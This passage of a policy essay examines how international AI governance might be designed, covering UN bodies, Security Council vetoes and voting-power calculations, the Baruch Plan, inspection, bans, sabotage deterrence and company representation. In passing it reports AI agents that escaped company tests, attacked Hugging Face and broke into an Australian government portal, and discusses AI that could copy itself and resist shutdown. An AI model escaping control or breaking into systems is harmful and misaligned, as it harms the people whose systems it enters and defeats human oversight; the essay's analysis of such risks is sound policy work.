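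A channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined. The threshold could also delay a warning, because officials may not think that an escaped AI affects national security when it has only begun to rent servers. Companies add another delay, because a government cannot pass on a warning until a company has told it about the problem.

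### The General Assembly's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, has been much more active on AI. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in its September 2026 general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. In August 2025 it created two bodies on AI, which Guterres said would give every country "a seat at the table".

| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
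|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| What it does | Reviews existing research, and publishes an annual summary and shorter briefs | Meets once a year to compare policies and discuss cooperation |
| What it can decide | What the evidence supports | Nothing binding, and the co-chairs publish a summary of the discussion |
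| What it cannot do | Tell governments which policy to adopt, or inspect a company | Make law, impose penalties or give orders to the Security Council |
| Scope | Civilian AI | Civilian AI |

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the appointments because no country has a veto in the Assembly, but the panel still depends on American companies for much of its evidence.

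The panel has already shown how it could be useful to the Council. Days before the September meeting, it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face, concluding that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents. Bengio then briefed the Council, but only because France, as president, chose to invite him, and the next president doesn't have to. The panel's limit to civilian AI could also cause problems, because the same model may be used as both a research assistant and a military tool, and the panel is allowed to examine only the civilian use.

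Other UN bodies deal with the military side of AI. UNIDIR has run a roundtable on AI and security with Microsoft since 2024, and it held its first global conference on AI, security and ethics in March 2025. It can bring diplomats and engineers together and publish advice, but it cannot bind anyone. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a forum that decides by consensus. In November 2026 about 100 countries tried and failed to start talks there on a binding treaty, so negotiations had not begun on the weapons treaty that Guterres wanted by the end of that year.

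## Would a body built like the Security Council suit decisions about AI?

Any country can block agreement in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, because that forum decides by consensus. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, worked in much the same way. The Security Council gives only five states a veto, and a similar body for AI would have to settle which states should have one and what they could block.

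### Why five states have a veto

The League of Nations had up to 58 members, and most of its decisions needed the agreement of every member present. After invading Manchuria in 1931, Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League (James 2024, *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*). The United States never joined, and the League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The Allied leaders of the Second World War wanted a new organisation that had fewer vetoes and included every major power.

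James shows that the leaders of the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union all wanted a veto, although many people believe Stalin forced it on the Americans. The leaders disagreed mainly about whether a state could use it in its own disputes. Stalin insisted that it could, since he expected to have few allies on the Council. American politicians soon saw the advantages. Roosevelt worried about what the Council might decide in a quarrel between the United States and Mexico, and Truman later wrote that the Senate would have rejected any arrangement without a veto. When smaller countries objected at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the Texan senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them that defeating the veto would destroy the Charter.

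The veto also prevented the Council from voting for a world war. The Council's founders expected the permanent members' military chiefs to direct UN forces together, which they could hardly do while fighting one another. Australia's Herbert Evatt, who led the opposition to the veto, accepted it for the use of force because the great powers would do the fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. The smaller countries won part of this argument when Stalin overruled his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who had demanded a veto even over what the Council could discuss.

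Evatt's distinction works well for AI. A veto makes sense for a proposal to shut down a data centre in the United States or China by force, because either country could respond with nuclear weapons. There is no comparable reason for a veto over what counts as a reportable incident or whether to publish a technical finding, and the country with the most to hide could use it to stop an inquiry.

The argument that vetoes keep powerful states inside the institution is harder to dismiss. The United States and China already have vetoes in the Security Council, and they might refuse to join an AI body that could outvote them. Even if they joined, a government's promise might achieve less than it did in 1945, when governments controlled the armies they promised. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year,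 while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. American membership would restrain AI development only if Washington could make American companies comply. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party clearly controls China's companies.

### Which states would qualify?

Only the United States and China stand out on most measures of AI leadership. According to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), together they have 90% of the world's computing power and 70% of its top machine-learning researchers. The figures below for computing power and models are from Segal.

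| Measure | States it favours | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The United States, with about 75% of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, and China, with 15% | No other state comes close, so it could justify only two seats |
| Notable models | The United States, with 40 in 2024, and China, with 15. All of Europe had three | A few companies' decisions can change the count within a year |
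| Chip supply | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States | Taiwan is not a UN member |
| Population | India, China, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan | A large population does not give a state control over AI |

None of these measures would rank France, Britain or Russia ahead of the others. But an AI lead alone does not make a state dangerous to coerce. If Singapore trained the world's best model, other countries could cut off its supply of chips without risking a world war, whereas Russia can answer force with nuclear weapons regardless of how good its models are. The argument about war therefore supports vetoes for heavily armed states, and would support them for AI leaders only if AI let those states do similar damage.

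The original five permanent members were not chosen strictly by strength either. According to James, Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and the United States wanted China as one in Asia. Roosevelt considered Brazil as a sixth, France nearly declined its seat, and Stalin would have preferred only two permanent members.

The choice of five permanent members has lasted eighty years because any change to the Charter needs the consent of all five. It would be unwise to give states permanent seats on an AI body based on how many chips they had in 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has a more flexible system. Each year its outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any region not represented among the ten. The agency's members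 elect the rest of the Board, and no state has a veto. An AI body could copy this system, though reserving seats for the leading AI states would give governments another reason to race to develop AI.

### How much is a veto worth?

In 1954 the American scholars Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a way to measure voting power. They supposed that members back a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose support makes it pass is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

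In a committee of A, B and C, where a proposal needs two votes and A has a veto, the members can vote in six possible orders. B is pivotal in ABC and C is pivotal in ACB. A is pivotal in the other four, because nothing can pass until A agrees. A therefore has 67% of the power, and B and C have about 17% each, although each member has one vote.

In the Security Council, an elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight members ahead can come in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and the six behind in 6! orders. Out of 15! orders in all, the elected member's share is

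84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.00186, or about 0.19%.

The ten elected members together have 1.9% of the voting power, and the five permanent members split the rest equally. Each permanent member therefore has 19.6%, about 105 times as much as an elected member. If a sixth state received a veto and the threshold rose to ten votes of sixteen, an elected member would be pivotal only when it voted tenth, and its share would be 84 × 9! × 6! / 16!, or about 0.10%.

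| Council | Votes needed | Each veto holder | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the enlargement of 1965 | 7 of 11 | 19.7% | 0.22% |
| Today | 9 of 15 | 19.6% | 0.19% |
| With a sixth permanent member that has a veto | 10 of 16 | 16.5% | 0.10% |
| With a sixth permanent member that has no veto | 10 of 16 | 19.4% | 0.26% |
| With no vetoes | 9 of 15 | – | 6.7% |

Adding four elected seats in 1965 hardly changed the permanent members' voting power. Adding a sixth veto would reduce each permanent member's share of voting power by about three percentage points and cut each elected member's small share by nearly half. A permanent seat without a veto would give its holder very little power by this measure, so a country such as India would have good reason to hold out for the veto.

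Giving states votes in proportion to their computing power would be even more lopsided. On Segal's figures, the United States would have 75 votes, China 15 and everyone else 10. With a simple majority, the United States would be pivotal in every order and hold all the power. If a decision needed 80 votes, the United States would need five more, from either China or the other states. If those other states always voted together, they would have 17% of the power, the same as China, and the United States would have 67%, as in the committee of three.

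The index treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. It ignores abstention, which lets a permanent member tolerate a resolution without supporting it, and the money, troops or expertise that give some members influence over others. It also understates the power of elected members as a group, since any seven of them can block a resolution by refusing to support it. Most of a permanent member's 19.6% is power to block decisions. If each permanent member had an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all five would accept it 59% of the time. Adding a sixth would reduce that to 53%.

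### Alternatives to a council

Governments could also inspect AI projects, own them jointly, ban some of them, or threaten to wreck them. These approaches differ in who decides, what other states could verify, and who could block a decision.

| Design | Who decides | What other states could check | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, applied to AI | An international authority that owns or licenses dangerous work | Whether anyone else is running a very large training site | Nobody in law, though a strong state could resist |
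| Inspection agency | A board of states, by majority | Chips, electricity use and company records | A state that refuses entry, or a permanent member if the case reaches the Security Council |
| Joint laboratory | The member governments | The laboratory's own work | In practice, the host country |
| Treaty against superintelligence | The states that sign | Large data centres, but not every new research method | Any leading state that stays out |
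| Two-power arrangement | The United States and China | Whatever each lets the other see | Either of them |
| Threat of sabotage | Each government for itself | Whatever its spies find out | Nobody |

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan*, an American proposal for nuclear energy, to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, license and inspect the rest, and stay ahead of everyone else in research. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of states that broke the rules. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," Baruch said. He thought a state might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only twelve months if it seized one of the Authority's plants.

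The plan would have made inspection much easier. Because only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, a plant run by anyone else would have been an obvious violation, and inspectors would not have had to judge its purpose. The equivalent for AI would be an authority with the sole right to train models above a certain size. It could probably spot a rival site with hundreds of thousands of chips, but not a powerful model on a single server.

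Delegates privately called the clause on the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The commission still approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, in a report that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces. Soviet diplomats complained that the Americans could always count on a majority. They also wanted the bombs banned first, but the plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely, though he did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb the next year.

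Abolishing the veto would have removed only the legal obstacle to punishing a great power. The Council could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but other states would still have had to fight it. The same would be true today of the United States or China. Voting without a veto would be more useful for lesser penalties that other states could apply without a war, such as a ban on selling chips to the offender.

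### Inspectors and a shared laboratory

An agency like the IAEA would check what states and companies were doing without changing who owns the technology. Such checks have worked reasonably well for nuclear material. Inspectors have access to declared sites in most of the world, and the IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage calls for common safety standards, verification and incentives to comply. He argues that competition is already making companies careless about safety.

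Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, doubt that inspection can work as it does for nuclear material. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and closely intertwined. Inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. An agency might count chips and measure electricity use much less intrusively, but those measurements would not show whether a data centre was being used to design medicines or plan cyber attacks.

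The IAEA also has an advantage that an AI agency would lack, because it mainly verifies that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have such weapons are the Security Council's permanent members, and they open sites to inspectors only by choice. An AI agency that similarly exempted the countries leading in AI would miss nearly everything it was set up to find.

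A joint laboratory would avoid some of this, because each member could have its own scientists working there. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each. Governments that shared the results would have less reason to race one another. The European Commission began a pilot called RAISE in November 2025 to pool researchers, data and computing power for science, but it has no authority over what companies build. Karl Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would moderate American behaviour.

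The worst problem with a joint laboratory is that the country hosting it could seize it. Baruch wanted to spread nuclear plants around the world so that no country could seize them all, and even a seized plant would have taken about a year to yield a bomb. A government that seized an AI laboratory could use the finished model the same day. Keeping copies of the model in several countries would reduce the host's advantage but give thieves more places to steal it from. And if the laboratory lost control of its model, the AI would already be running on the best computers available, under the protection of several governments.

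### A ban or a deal between two powers

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that Britain should ban superintelligence domestically and then assemble a coalition for a global ban. By superintelligence he means AI vastly more capable than humans in every field. He argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligent AI would be a threat in its own right because it could copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down. He says no state has an interest in anyone building something that no one can control.

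This is a strong argument for any government that accepts its premise. But a government that thinks its own scientists could control the system will see a ban as giving up an enormous advantage, and will likely suspect that its rivals are continuing in secret. The ban therefore needs either much better verification than now exists or much wider agreement that control is impossible.

It also needs a definition. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a private member's bill in the British Parliament that would make it a crime to develop AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around human authorities. The bill would also oblige the government to seek a global ban, though private members' bills rarely become law. Nobody can be sure that a model has this ability until it exists, so the bill also restricts earlier steps in development.

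A deal between the United States and China would need far fewer signatures and would cover about nine-tenths of the world's computing power, on Winter-Levy and Leicht's figures. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that the danger is extreme enough for the two countries to treat it as a shared problem. However, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an agreement to limit AI. The two governments have since agreed only to hold further talks and to set up a channel for incidents.

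Vaynman and Volpe propose something in between, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware or giving it verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Marking military AI would make arms agreements easier to check, because each side could identify the systems it was counting, but it would do much less about loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company's own tests, so a mark on military systems would have revealed nothing about them.

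### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, assume that rival states will not trust one another. They argue that if one state seemed about to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to seek such dominance. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is especially attractive because it needs no treaty, inspectors or votes.

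The threat also has to be credible, and Mueller gives several reasons why it might not be. America's AI industry is large and scattered among many companies, so an attacker might not be able to stop it. A secret cyber attack is hard to attribute, so it is tempting to try and difficult to punish. Retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is behind in AI, because it could lose a second-rate project in exchange for destroying the best one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the threat more stable by agreeing on how far each kind of attack would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

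A state's reasons for attacking a rival's data centre depend partly on what losing the AI race would mean. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains preventive war, argues in the same collection that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons in a single strike. The attacker could not rehearse the operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off any network. If he is right, a state that came second would still be safe from invasion and would have less reason to attack. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. He advises the US government not to exaggerate AI's military promise, though he acknowledges that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

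Kreps worries most about the period when no one knows how far a rival has got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, whereas Brundage thinks the speed itself causes accidents. If she is right, sabotage could increase the danger by prolonging the uncertainty and encouraging governments to hide their projects.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that attacking it would seem pointless. A government that fears sabotage would find this more attractive than remaining vulnerable, but resilience would weaken the threat on which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely. Data centres that a foreign power cannot easily knock out may also be harder for their own government to shut down if it loses control of the AI inside, unless engineers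 build in a separate way to stop the AI.

### Countries with no leading AI

Most countries could suffer from these decisions without taking part in them. In June 2026 an American company's agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia had no vote when the Security Council discussed loss of control that September. A deal between two powers would also exclude Australia. Segal adds that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. He reports that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to gain some independence by leading in one part of the supply chain, but he is unsure whether they can.

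CNAS, an American think tank, studied how human-level AI would change US-China competition and recommended programmes to cushion the technology's effects on societies in the US and abroad (CNAS 2026). Such programmes could be valuable, but the countries they helped would still have no say in what caused the harm.

Less powerful states have a practical claim to a vote as well as a moral one. Escaped copies of an AI might run on servers in their territory, and their banks, hospitals and ministries might notice the damage first. The leading powers would need these states to disconnect servers and report incidents promptly, and governments are more likely to enforce rules that they helped write.

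But giving each country one vote would create a different imbalance. The least populous two-thirds of UN members contain only about 8% of the world's people, and they could outvote both AI powers, the United States and China. Those two countries would be unlikely to accept binding rules on those terms.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a possible model for a compromise. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already controls by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind all of them. At first, the states in favour also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment replaced this condition with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but each group knows that the other cannot outvote it.

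An AI body could similarly require two majorities, one of all members and one of a group of leading AI states chosen each year. If that group had ten members, neither the United States nor China could block a technical standard alone, but if only those two qualified, each would have a veto.

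## Should AI companies, scientists and the public have seats beside governments?

An AI body that required two separate majorities of states would still leave out the companies that train the models, even though those companies would have to carry out most of its decisions. It would also leave out independent scientists and the people AI affects. Some writers want companies to take part because they think the largest ones already have powers that used to belong to states.

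### The technopolar argument

In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that a handful of technology companies had become powerful enough to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. He called this a "technopolar" moment and described three possible futures. Companies might replace governments as the main rulers of a global digital order, states might reassert control over a divided internet, or state dominance might give way to an order led by companies.

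None of Bremmer's three scenarios came true in full. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a summary of his 2025 revision, he describes a hybrid. In the United States a few firms and their leaders have great influence over public policy, in China firms serve the Communist Party, and most other countries are caught between the two. He thinks some American technology leaders have gone from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it. His main example is Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Within weeks of the article, Musk had left the government and quarrelled with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Musk's influence depended on the president's favour, so it was much less secure than a state's authority.

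Bremmer's most striking case is from the war in Ukraine. Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online through its Starlink satellites after Russia invaded in 2022. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with sea drones. He refused, and according to Bremmer even the Pentagon could not change his mind. This meant that a businessman decided whether an army could carry out an operation. The Pentagon has since bought Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract, which gives it more say than it had when it could only ask.

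The usual historical precedent is the British East India Company. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that by the nineteenth century it had a private army, a system of government and tax revenue. No AI company commands an army or taxes anyone. The East India Company traded under a Crown charter, and Parliament gradually took away its powers. Parliament first regulated the company in 1773, ended most of its trading monopoly in India in 1813, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion. This took 85 years, partly because many members of Parliament owned the company's stock.

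Singh and Reuel argue that AI companies can gain power without states losing it. Governments give AI firms subsidies, chips and protection from competition law, while the firms give governments surveillance tools, military software and economic growth. Singh and Reuel cite an earlier study that did not expect technology companies to replace states, but warned that the companies' wealth could let them "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore political power". This seems to describe the danger better than the idea of a rival sovereign does. It also makes it harder to decide whether companies should have seats, since a seat might give them another way to capture a government.

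### What governments can still make companies do

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US government had told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on export controls. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried about a way to bypass safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, but it complied. By early July it was offering Fable 5 again.

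Bremmer had written a year earlier that no government could move fast enough to rein in the AI companies. In this case a letter was enough to stop a product. But stopping a product takes much less knowledge than writing a good rule for it, and Bremmer mainly had rules in mind.

The Pentagon had less success with the same company. In a dispute that became public in February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude because it feared that the model could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The government then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The judges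 had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law applied to Anthropic's actions, whatever its motives, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

The appeals court's reasoning partly supports Bremmer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On this reasoning, a company that trains a model keeps some influence over what a customer can do with it, even when the customer is the Pentagon. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,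 expects it to do so.

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. But it could not make Anthropic supply the model it wanted, and a court had stopped it from punishing the company for speaking out. So Washington can more easily forbid an American company to do something than force it to.

Other governments have less control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model. A year later Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, after users made sexualised images of real people with it. The blocks led xAI to restrict the feature because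 it wanted customers. Australia had no such leverage over the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal, because it did not know about the agent.

AI companies are far from sovereign in the countries where they have their staff and computers. To most other countries they are more like foreign powers, because those countries can close their markets to a company but cannot inspect its laboratories or stop a training run.

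### Four grounds for a seat

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) makes the best-known case for including companies. Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection AI at the time. He and Bremmer argue that governments "neither understand nor control AI", so any arrangement that excludes the companies is bound to fail. They want companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, but without the same rights as states, which would keep a final veto. They would also give places to scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society organisations, because they think these groups have knowledge of AI, power over it or a stake in its effects.

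Another ground for a seat is accountability to a public. Bremmer and Suleyman implicitly rely on it when they deny companies the rights of states, because other countries recognise a state as acting on behalf of its citizens.

| | Power to carry out a decision | Exposure to its effects | Knowledge | Accountability to a public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Can stop a training run or withdraw a model | Mostly financial | Greatest about their own models | To shareholders, courts and regulators |
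| Independent scientists | Very little | The same as other people's | Broad, but often dependent on companies for access | To other scientists |
| Unions and civil society groups | Some, through strikes and campaigns | Often direct, for the people they represent | Good on harm at work and in communities | To members or donors |
| Governments | Legal, and strongest over companies at home | Through their citizens | Uneven | To voters, in democracies |

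Companies' best claim to a seat is that they have the power to carry out the rules. A council that ordered a model's withdrawal, for example, would need to know whether the developer could find all the copies. But that power is a poor reason to give companies a vote on whether to adopt a rule. Factory owners control how much their chimneys pollute, and governments consult them about filters without giving them a vote on pollution limits.

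Scientists have a strong claim to decide what the evidence shows, as members of the UN's scientific panel on AI already do, and a much weaker claim to decide policy. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a model will escape from a test, but the estimate does not settle how large a chance the public should accept in return for new medicines.

Exposure is the most democratic ground for a seat, but it is the hardest to apply because nearly everyone is exposed. Governments say they represent their people, but not all of them hold free elections. Civil society groups can speak up for people whom a government ignores, but these groups are also unelected, and the best-funded ones tend to be in rich countries. Another method is to choose ordinary people by lot. Ireland did this in 2016 with an assembly of 99 citizens, who recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and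 voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery for a Global Assembly on climate change. Such a group can resemble the population far better than campaigners do, but it is more suitable for advising governments than for binding them, because it is temporary and voters can't remove its members.

A single seat for "industry" would also require companies in different positions to share a representative. OpenAI would share one with Hugging Face, another AI business, which OpenAI's agents attacked. The same seat would cover cloud providers, which rent out computers that an escaped AI might use, and banks and hospitals, which are potential victims.

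### How other institutions include non-governments

Most AI diplomacy is already described as "multi-stakeholder", meaning that it includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examines how this works in practice, using public documents, interviews with officials and Natorski's own attendance at meetings up to mid-2025. It finds that states kept the decisive role by choosing the agenda, negotiating the final text and controlling how it was carried out, while others mostly took part in consultations.

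Experts from government, industry, unions and universities helped draft the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but government committees finished and adopted them. More than 2,000 people attended the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint statement beforehand. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies signed a pledge separate from the governments' declarations. The Council of Europe held the most sensitive stage of negotiations on its AI convention without observers, at the request of the United States.

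Natorski studied the formal process and notes that companies and others may influence governments indirectly. Most of the agreements he examined are not legally binding, so states may have the final say on a declaration while companies go on deciding which models to train and release.

Institutions in other fields have given non-governments more defined rights.

| Institution | Who takes part besides governments | What they may do | What governments keep |
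|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Employers and workers from each country | Speak and vote on labour treaties | Half the votes, and the choice of whether to ratify |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Companies, universities and other "sector members", which pay to join | Propose and draft technical standards | Votes on treaties and on standards with policy or regulatory effects |
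| ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names | Network operators, registries, businesses and internet users | Help choose the board and make policy | Formal advice, but no vote on the board |
| UN Security Council, rule 39 | Anyone the Council considers competent to help it | Give information at a meeting when invited | Every vote, and the decision to invite |

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives people outside government a larger role than any other treaty-making body does. Each of its 187 member countries may send two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference. They vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government. A government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. If it names only one of the two, that delegate may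 speak but not vote, which discourages governments from sending only the side they prefer.

A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or 499 if all 748 delegates vote. Governments have 374 votes, so even if they all agreed, they would need 125 more from employers or workers. Employers have 187 votes, which gives an organised industry real influence but not a veto, because blocking a convention would take 250. They would need another 63 votes, such as both votes of 32 governments.

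This arrangement would be difficult to copy for AI. Every country has employers and workers, but only a few have companies that train the most capable models. If each country sent one AI company, most industry delegates would come from firms that buy or resell AI, and the developers whose conduct was at issue would have only a handful of votes. If only the leading developers voted, American and Chinese firms would hold most of the industry's votes. Workers would be easier to represent, but they are only one of the groups that AI affects.

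In the ITU, companies have influence because they help draft standards, and technical decisions are often made during drafting. Their engineers also know whether a proposed standard would work. An AI body could let companies help draft a common format for incident reports or a method of measuring computing power, with governments voting on anything that limited what companies could do. Membership fees are a drawback for small charities, which also usually can't send engineers to every meeting as a large company can.

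ICANN, the non-profit corporation in California that manages internet domain names, reverses the usual arrangement by making governments advisers. Its board has sixteen voting members, and the governments' committee sends only a non-voting liaison. If governments give advice by consensus, the board needs 60% of its members to reject it. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied for the internet ending ".amazon". Brazil and Peru, which share the Amazon region, objected, and in 2013 the governments' committee advised against the application. The board turned Amazon down, but the company won an independent review in 2017 and eventually got the name. Overriding governments' objections is tolerable for domain names, although Brazil disagreed. It would be much less tolerable if a company won the right to run a dangerous model over the objections of the countries where the harm might occur.

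Rule 39 of the Security Council's rules of procedure gives outsiders the smallest role. The Council may invite people to supply information, as it did with Altman and Amodei, but each invitation covers only one meeting. Inviting a speaker is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can veto it, but a speaker whom most members oppose will not be invited.

### Would the companies write their own rules?

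The main objection to giving companies a seat is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want, and often want it to keep competitors out. Capture can therefore make rules too strict as well as too weak. If today's leading AI companies helped design a licence, they might favour tests that a new firm could not afford. They might also attack open models on safety grounds when their main concern was competition, whereas Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has an interest in defending them.

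A regulator that lacks expertise can fall into this trap. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification of the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing staff withheld important information about new flight-control software, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Congress then tightened supervision of company employees who do certification work. AI is a close parallel because developers often know far more about a model than any official does, which makes it tempting to let them certify their own work.

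Bremmer and Suleyman want governments to guard against capture, but they think rules made without the companies would fail because governments would not understand what they were regulating. They have a point, since the French foreign minister misunderstood why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a rule based on his account would have protected the wrong thing. Bremmer and Suleyman also expect companies that help make the rules from the start to behave better, which would spare governments a hard struggle to restrain them later.

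The claim that governments do not understand AI was stronger in 2023 than it is now. AISI runs its own tests of new models, and some of its findings about cyber attacks are more detailed than what companies publish. Governments mainly lack information about events inside the companies, such as failed safeguards, escapes and internal warnings, and the companies can supply it without having a vote.

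The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best evidence that companies can contribute without a vote. Engineers from companies that made or used ozone-depleting chemicals served on its technical committees and assessed which substitutes worked. Governments used the assessments to tighten the limits on those chemicals. The engineers had a reason to be candid, since several of their employers hoped to sell the substitutes and rival firms could check what they said. AI companies might check one another in the same way on technical matters, but probably not where they all benefit from weaker rules.

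Governments took the opposite approach with tobacco. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires its parties to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. That is sensible when governments want people to stop using a product and do not need its makers' help to write the rules. Most governments want to use AI, and they would need the developers' help in an emergency, so excluding developers completely would be a mistake.

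Excluding companies would not prevent capture. A company can lobby its own government in private, hire former officials and pay for research. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, while lawmakers were considering stricter rules for such models. The public learned of this only when Time published the documents the next year. A company that presents its case at an open meeting, with critics in the room, may have less improper influence than one that can speak only to ministers. This is a good argument for letting companies speak, provided they do not also keep lobbying in private.

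### Speaking, disclosing and voting

An institution can give companies a right to speak, a duty to disclose information, or a vote, each without the others. People who debate whether companies should have "a seat at the table" often treat the three as one.

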